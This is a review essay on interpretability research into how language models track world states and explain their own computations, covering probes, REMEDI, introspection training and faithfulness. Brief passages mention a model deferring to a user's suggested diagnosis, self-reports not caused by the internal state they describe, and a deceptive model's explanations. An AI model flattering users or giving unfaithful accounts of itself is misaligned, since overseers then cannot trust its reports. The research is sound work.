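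The evidence that the models keep no full record is less secure, because they weren't very good at the task in the setting the researchers probed, and a model that does well might keep a better record. After one change to a box that wasn't empty, CodeLlama-13B listed the contents exactly right only 12.6 per cent of the time. The all-boxes result also held for Llama 3.1 70B, but that model scored 28.8 per cent after one change without worked examples, and 91.3 per cent with two.

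Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from the shuffling study because sentences about boxes name the objects they affect. A model can find the car by looking up sentences about the car. When the description of a shuffle gives only the positions that change, the model has nothing to look up and has to combine the changes. The shuffling models were also trained extensively on exactly that task. The two studies are therefore reasonably consistent, and neither found models simulating the changes step by step.

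### Why this doesn't overturn the 2021 result

The boxes study doesn't necessarily refute the 2021 paper, in which probes on BART and T5 could tell an emptied beaker from an untouched one. BART and T5 have encoders, which can record a later change at a beaker's first mention. Decoder-only models such as CodeLlama and Llama can't do this, and Tang and colleagues found that their models mostly worked out the state only once the question came.

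Another difference is that the 2021 probe read each beaker's state from the words about that beaker, while the all-boxes probe required a single token to hold the state of every box. The 2021 probe's success therefore did not imply that a single token would hold the full state.

Training also differed, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned most of their 2021 models on texts about beakers or text adventures. Without fine-tuning, BART's score for whole Alchemy states fell from 7.6 to 1.1 per cent, though the effect on individual beakers was smaller. A fair comparison would use the same probes, texts and training for both architectures.

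If Kim and Schuster were right that the word "drain" had simply left a mark on the beaker, the removal tag in CodeLlama is much the same kind of mark, except that it attaches to the object instead of the container.

A model's task may also determine how much of the state it keeps. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Zichao Li, Cao and Cheung had models move objects between containers to reach a goal. Fine-tuning and more advanced pretraining made the models' representations favour what mattered for the goal over a full description of the world. This suits a task in which only one box matters, but it would work poorly for a story in which anything might come up next.

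### Board games and city maps

Games give researchers a world with exact rules and a state that the text never spells out. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li (not Belinda Li) and his colleagues trained a GPT-style model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A move can flip many of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly give the colour of each square. The model wasn't given the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to make legal moves, and probes could recover the board from its hidden representations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that a linear probe was enough in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven models, including BART and T5, and found that the models learned very similar features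 of the board.

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the example of a Connect-4 grid with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until it is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. They proposed a harder test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The Othello model trained on random legal games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, even though both had passed the earlier tests.

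They also trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models' turns were legal almost every time, and probes could usually identify the current intersection. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the routes of a model trained on random journeys, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. That model treated two routes to the same place as equivalent only half the time. Another model, trained on shortest routes, produced nearly all valid journeys. When the researchers forced detours by replacing a tenth of its turns with the legal ones it gave the lowest probability, only 6 per cent of its journeys were valid.

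Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-journey model did contain a good map after all. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from its hidden representations with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and changing the encoded position changed the next turn to suit the new position. The model had trouble tracking its position. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long, unfamiliar journeys the signal for the current intersection weakens until the signal for a wrong one can override it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys with only legal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. This explanation does not fit the shortest-route model, because the same method could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of its intersections.

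## Training models to describe the world and themselves

The 2021 experiments left open where a model's mistakes come from. Li's master's thesis distinguishes two types of error, which need different remedies. A model can represent the wrong state, or it can represent the right state and still write a sentence that doesn't fit it. If a model already represents the chest as empty but writes that someone takes an apple out of it, a better representation of the chest won't help.

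In principle, a probe can tell the two apart. If the probe reads "empty" but the model writes about the apple, the fault lies in the writing. A wrong reading is harder to interpret because the error may be in the probe rather than the model. In Alchemy, for example, a full decoder recovered far more from BART's encodings than the linear probe did. Researchers can also train a model to represent states better and see whether its writing improves.

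### Making a model describe the situation

Li, Nye and Andreas (2023), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, did this with BART. During training, the encoder feeds two decoders. One predicts the next sentence as usual, and the other has to write out the current situation, for example "The chest is empty. You hold the key." Training maximises

log p(next sentence | text so far) + log p(situation | text so far)

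where the second term applies only to texts that come with a description. The researchers then discard the extra decoder. This leaves an ordinary BART, but its encoder has had to record the situation in the same representations that the remaining decoder reads.

GPT-3 would have been expensive to retrain, so they used a prompt instead. Each example in the prompt listed the known facts before the continuation, and GPT-3 then wrote its own list before continuing a new text.

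Such descriptions take a lot of work to write, so the method also fills in missing ones. The model proposes several candidates for a text and keeps the one with the highest value of

p(situation | text so far) × p(next sentence | situation)

Knowing what happens next makes this easier. The December 2022 preprint gives the example of Tom, who packs his gloves in a suitcase and checks it in at the airport. In the next sentence, he boards the plane without his gloves, so a useful description includes the fact that he doesn't have them. BART is trained on the chosen descriptions and then generates better ones. For GPT-3, the chosen descriptions are added to the prompt as further examples.

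One test used the game TextWorld and measured the percentage of the model's proposed actions that the game accepted. The other used TRIP, a collection of five-sentence stories in which the model had to spot physically impossible events, such as someone typing on a broken keyboard. The model got credit for a story only if all its judgements about that story were right.

| Descriptions supplied | BART, TextWorld | BART, TRIP | GPT-3, TextWorld | GPT-3, TRIP |
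|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 ± 2.4 | 36.5 ± 3.5 | 67.4 | 59.5 |
| For some texts | 80.5 ± 1.8 | 43.6 ± 1.0 | 68.5 | 58.2 |
| For some texts, with the rest inferred | 83.4 ± 1.4 | 43.6 ± 1.0 | 75.6 | 67.1 |
| For all texts | 81.5 ± 1.5 | 43.0 ± 1.7 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| None, but ten times as much text | 83.6 ± 2.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Li and colleagues trained BART on 1,000 examples, and "some" means 500 of them had descriptions. On TextWorld, those 500 descriptions plus the inferred ones helped about as much as 9,000 additional texts. But the ± figures are standard errors over eight runs, and most of the TextWorld ranges overlap. Even the gain from 79.4 to 83.4 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming independent runs, so it could be chance. The evidence for the TRIP gain is somewhat stronger. The GPT-3 gains are larger, but Li and colleagues ran each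 prompt only once.

The preprint reports that BART's proposals covered about the same share of the valid actions as before, and GPT-3's covered more, so the models didn't become more coherent by repeating a few safe actions.

The choice of facts in the descriptions also mattered. Training BART on the full state of the game, including rooms the player had never seen, gave 78.0 per cent, no better than training on text alone. Restricting the descriptions to facts the player could know gave 79.7 per cent. Only facts that were both known and relevant to what could happen next seemed to help, giving 81.5 per cent. For example, a locked door in the player's current room is relevant, but an empty chest left behind in the attic is not. This comparison used only four runs per condition, and the error range for relevant facts overlaps with that for text alone, though not with that for the full state.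 Still, the pattern makes sense, because an encoder can't learn to infer facts that the text doesn't reveal.

GPT-3's results don't reveal much about its hidden representations because the facts were in the text it was given. BART's results are more informative because it had no written description when tested, so any real gain had to come from changes training had made inside the model. This suggests that some of BART's mistakes were errors in how it represented the state of the world, but doesn't show how many.

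### Editing what a model represents about one person

Retraining changes a model everywhere. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced a method called REMEDI that changes one fact about one thing. Suppose a text mentions Anita's law office, and the model goes on to call her a nurse. REMEDI replaces the hidden representation of "Anita" at one layer with

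h(Anita) + W h(is a lawyer) + b

Here h(is a lawyer) is the average of the model's representations of those words, and W and b turn it into an edit. REMEDI's components are similar to those of the 2021 probe, which learned to detect facts. REMEDI learns W and b by making the edit, running the model, and adjusting them until the desired continuation becomes more probable. For example, editing the representation of John to encode that he plays the oboe should make "John went to work at" more likely to continue with "the concert hall".

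The main experiments used GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion parameters. Given a sentence from someone's biography, GPT-J ranked the person's real occupation first among 28 options 55 per cent of the time. REMEDI raised this to 71 per cent using a vector computed from the same sentence, so GPT-J had failed to use information already in its prompt. But REMEDI's editor had trained on 5,000 people with known occupations, so it may have learned some of the links between phrases and jobs itself. With the biography removed from the prompt, accuracy was 66 per cent with the edit and 5 per cent without it.

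REMEDI can also override what a model learned in training, such as which sport the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays. When the prompt stated the new fact, GPT-J ranked the new answer above the old one 80.2 per cent of the time, and with REMEDI it did so 98.2 per cent of the time. A method called ROME, which rewrites the model's weights, reached 100 per cent but altered facts about related things in about a fifth of cases. REMEDI never did that, because it edits a single mention as the model runs.

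The edits also change other facts. After an edit gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler a career in opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice and studied in Rome. Hernandez and colleagues measured how closely descriptions of an edited subject resembled the originals, and REMEDI scored 24.8, against 40.5 for stating the new fact in the prompt. Some of these changes are reasonable, since an opera composer is more likely to be Italian, but one can't assume that an edit changes only the fact it targets.

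REMEDI was much worse at predicting errors. To predict whether GPT-J would ignore new information in its prompt, the researchers checked whether its representation of the subject was closer to the vector for the right fact or the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect prediction, this method scored 0.24, slightly better than a probe of the 2021 kind (0.18). A classifier trained directly on examples of GPT-J's mistakes scored 0.93, so the mistakes were predictable, but mostly not by comparing vectors. Either many of them didn't come from errors in GPT-J's representation of the state, or REMEDI's vectors are a poor way to read that representation.

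### Asking a model how it works

A game engine can check a model's description of a room. To check its description of its own workings, researchers need another source of right answers, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* takes them from interpretability experiments. Li and her co-authors ran the experiments on a target model, then trained an explainer model to predict the results from three kinds of question:

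- What does this feature represent? A feature is a direction in the hidden representations that becomes active on certain text. If one is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names". The explainer receives the feature itself, inserted where a word would normally go.
- What would activation patching do? The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers patch in part of its representation of "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer changes, and to what.
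- Did a hint matter? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer has to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

Without training, Qwen3-8B, an open model, gave a fully correct account of its own behaviour in only 5.0 per cent of patching cases and 8.9 per cent of hint cases. It hardly ever predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. After training, the two rates rose to 64.0 and 83.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen's behaviour, reached only 54.1 and 58.1 per cent.

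For features, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column below gives a language model's rating, out of 100, of how well each description matched the reference. The last column shows how well a description predicts where in a text a whole hidden representation's pattern is active. The explainers hadn't trained on whole representations.

| Explainer | Features | Whole representations |
|---|---|---|
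| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to translate the target's representations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final score in the middle column, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

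Li and her co-authors take these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model trained to explain itself does so better than other models trained to explain it. They admit that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the target stays frozen while a copy of it learns to explain, so the trained copy describes the model as it was before that training. None of the three questions concerns the state of a described world, though a probe's readings could in principle serve as training answers to questions about what a model represents as being in the chest.

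### The case for introspective interpretability

Li turned these experiments into a research programme in *Introspective Interpretability* (February 2026). (One copy of the essay is dated 2024, but it discusses work from 2025, and its own citation gives 2026.) Her example is a model that diagnoses acid reflux. A doctor who wants to know why could simply ask it, provided that training had made its answers faithful. Li calls a model introspective if it meets three conditions:

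- Self-consistency: what the model says about itself is accurate. If it tends to adopt the diagnosis a user suggests, it says so.
- Causality: a change in its behaviour changes its description, and vice versa. Training it to say that it ignores users' suggestions should make it ignore them more.
- Privileged access: it explains itself better than another model could with the same resources and access to its inputs and outputs.

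Li argues that training models to explain themselves scales better than having experts reverse-engineer them by hand, which requires specialised tools and a great deal of time. Models also grow faster than experts can analyse them. A model already works with its own representations, whereas an outside explainer must first learn to translate them. Li also expects a model trained on several kinds of question to combine those skills and answer new kinds. Users could ask follow-up questions in ordinary language, and developers might make such training a standard step.

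The data-efficiency result supports the point about translation. The rest is mostly prediction, and Li lists generalisation to new kinds of question among the open problems. She also writes that introspective methods beat outside explainers "by definition", which is true but isn't evidence for these methods, because a method that does worse doesn't count as introspective. It matters more how many useful questions models can answer this way, and so far the evidence comes from a few narrow tasks.

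Li doesn't expect introspection ever to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and she says researchers will still need the slower tools to produce training answers and check the results. She also concedes that a model can learn shortcuts. For example, it can guess without introspection that "Paris" matters more than "the" in a sentence about capitals. She adds that training a model to explain itself might harm its other abilities, and that the causality condition may be impossible to enforce for every kind of change.

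### Does privileged access amount to introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone can't establish introspection in the strong sense of a separate process that monitors the model's other processes. Everything a language model does uses its hidden representations. A model that labels a film review as positive, for example, uses its own representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. They therefore regard privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection, and also want evidence about the mechanism.

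Singh and colleagues re-examined other researchers' tests of models not trained to introspect. In one test, models seemed able to predict labels derived from their own hidden representations, but a simple classifier given only the input words did about as well. In another, models seemed to detect when researchers had altered their internal activity. But when Singh's team added cases in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, Llama-3.1-70B could barely distinguish these prompts from changes to its internal activity.

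Without rerunning Li's experiments, they offer a simpler explanation of her results, which is that a model is built to operate on its own representations, while any other model first has to learn their format. The feature scores fit this explanation well. Llama-3-8B explains Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself, which would be odd if the advantage came from being the same model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also improves a lot once it has learned to translate the representations. For features, then, "privileged access" seems to mean little more than having similar representations.

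The hint results are harder to explain this way. Both explainers read the question as ordinary text, so neither has to learn an unfamiliar format, yet self-explanation leads by 25 points, compared with 10 for patching. Qwen evidently has something that Llama couldn't get from the training examples. It may just be the ability to work out what it would answer without the hint, which is closer to rerunning the question than to inspecting itself. Li's definition is meant to exclude this by allowing the outsider to run the target model too. Llama couldn't run Qwen in this experiment. If it could, it might have compared Qwen's answers with and without the hint.

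So the experiments support privileged access in a weaker form than Li's own condition, and they don't show the separate monitoring process that Singh and colleagues have in mind. Li doesn't claim there is such a process, and she says her definition doesn't imply consciousness or self-awareness. The causality condition matters more to a doctor questioning a diagnosis, because an explanation that only correlates with the real reason may be wrong precisely when the case is unusual.

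A later experiment shows that a model's reports about its internal state can be accurate without being caused by that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activity of one of their own neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value mid-run, the reports often didn't change to match, and for neurons in late layers they were at chance unless the neuron's token came near the end of the text. The models had learned to infer the usual value from other clues. Overwriting values during training too, and rewarding the model for reporting the new ones, fixed most of the problem. It also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, though the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers outside the training.

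### Keeping explanations up to date

Li also warns in the essay that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour, and the explanations it is learning would then be out of date. Constantly recomputing them would take a lot of computing power.

Guo and colleagues found that this may often be unnecessary. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a hint, then trained it on explanations of those answers, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, even though every training example described the old. The rate was 82 per cent for moral judgements that might depend on how a story was framed, and 63 per cent for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. A second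 copy of Qwen, trained to explain the first copy's new behaviour, explained it less accurately than the first copy did, so the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to explain.

Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the effect reversed. Guo and colleagues think the explanations used in training have to agree often enough with what the model currently does. When they varied the agreement directly, the effect appeared at 70 per cent and vanished at 60. But it also survived training on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's behaviour only 53 per cent of the time, and a fixed threshold can't easily explain that. Perhaps another model's answers do less damage than random errors. Guo and colleagues also report counter-evidence from varying the learning rate, and call their account incomplete.

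The explanations also stayed mostly accurate when other training changed the model's behaviour. The researchers taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions without showing it explanations for them, and it then explained its answers correctly 90.5 per cent of the time. If this holds more widely, developers could ask a model what a round of training had changed, such as whether it now defers more to users.

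Guo and colleagues also looked for the kind of mechanistic evidence that Singh and colleagues want. They patched hidden representations at many positions and compared the effect on the model's answer with the effect on its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation draw on the same internal computation, as Li's causality condition requires. But Singh and colleagues count separate circuits as one sign of a monitoring process, and shared computation is closer to the opposite. The result therefore makes the explanations more trustworthy, but they still do not qualify as introspection in the strong sense.

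The method only works if the model's behaviour varies. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whoever is asking, can learn to answer "my answer would not change" every time and usually be right without examining its own behaviour. Guo and colleagues also trained each model on only one type of question, and they leave open whether explanations would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive.
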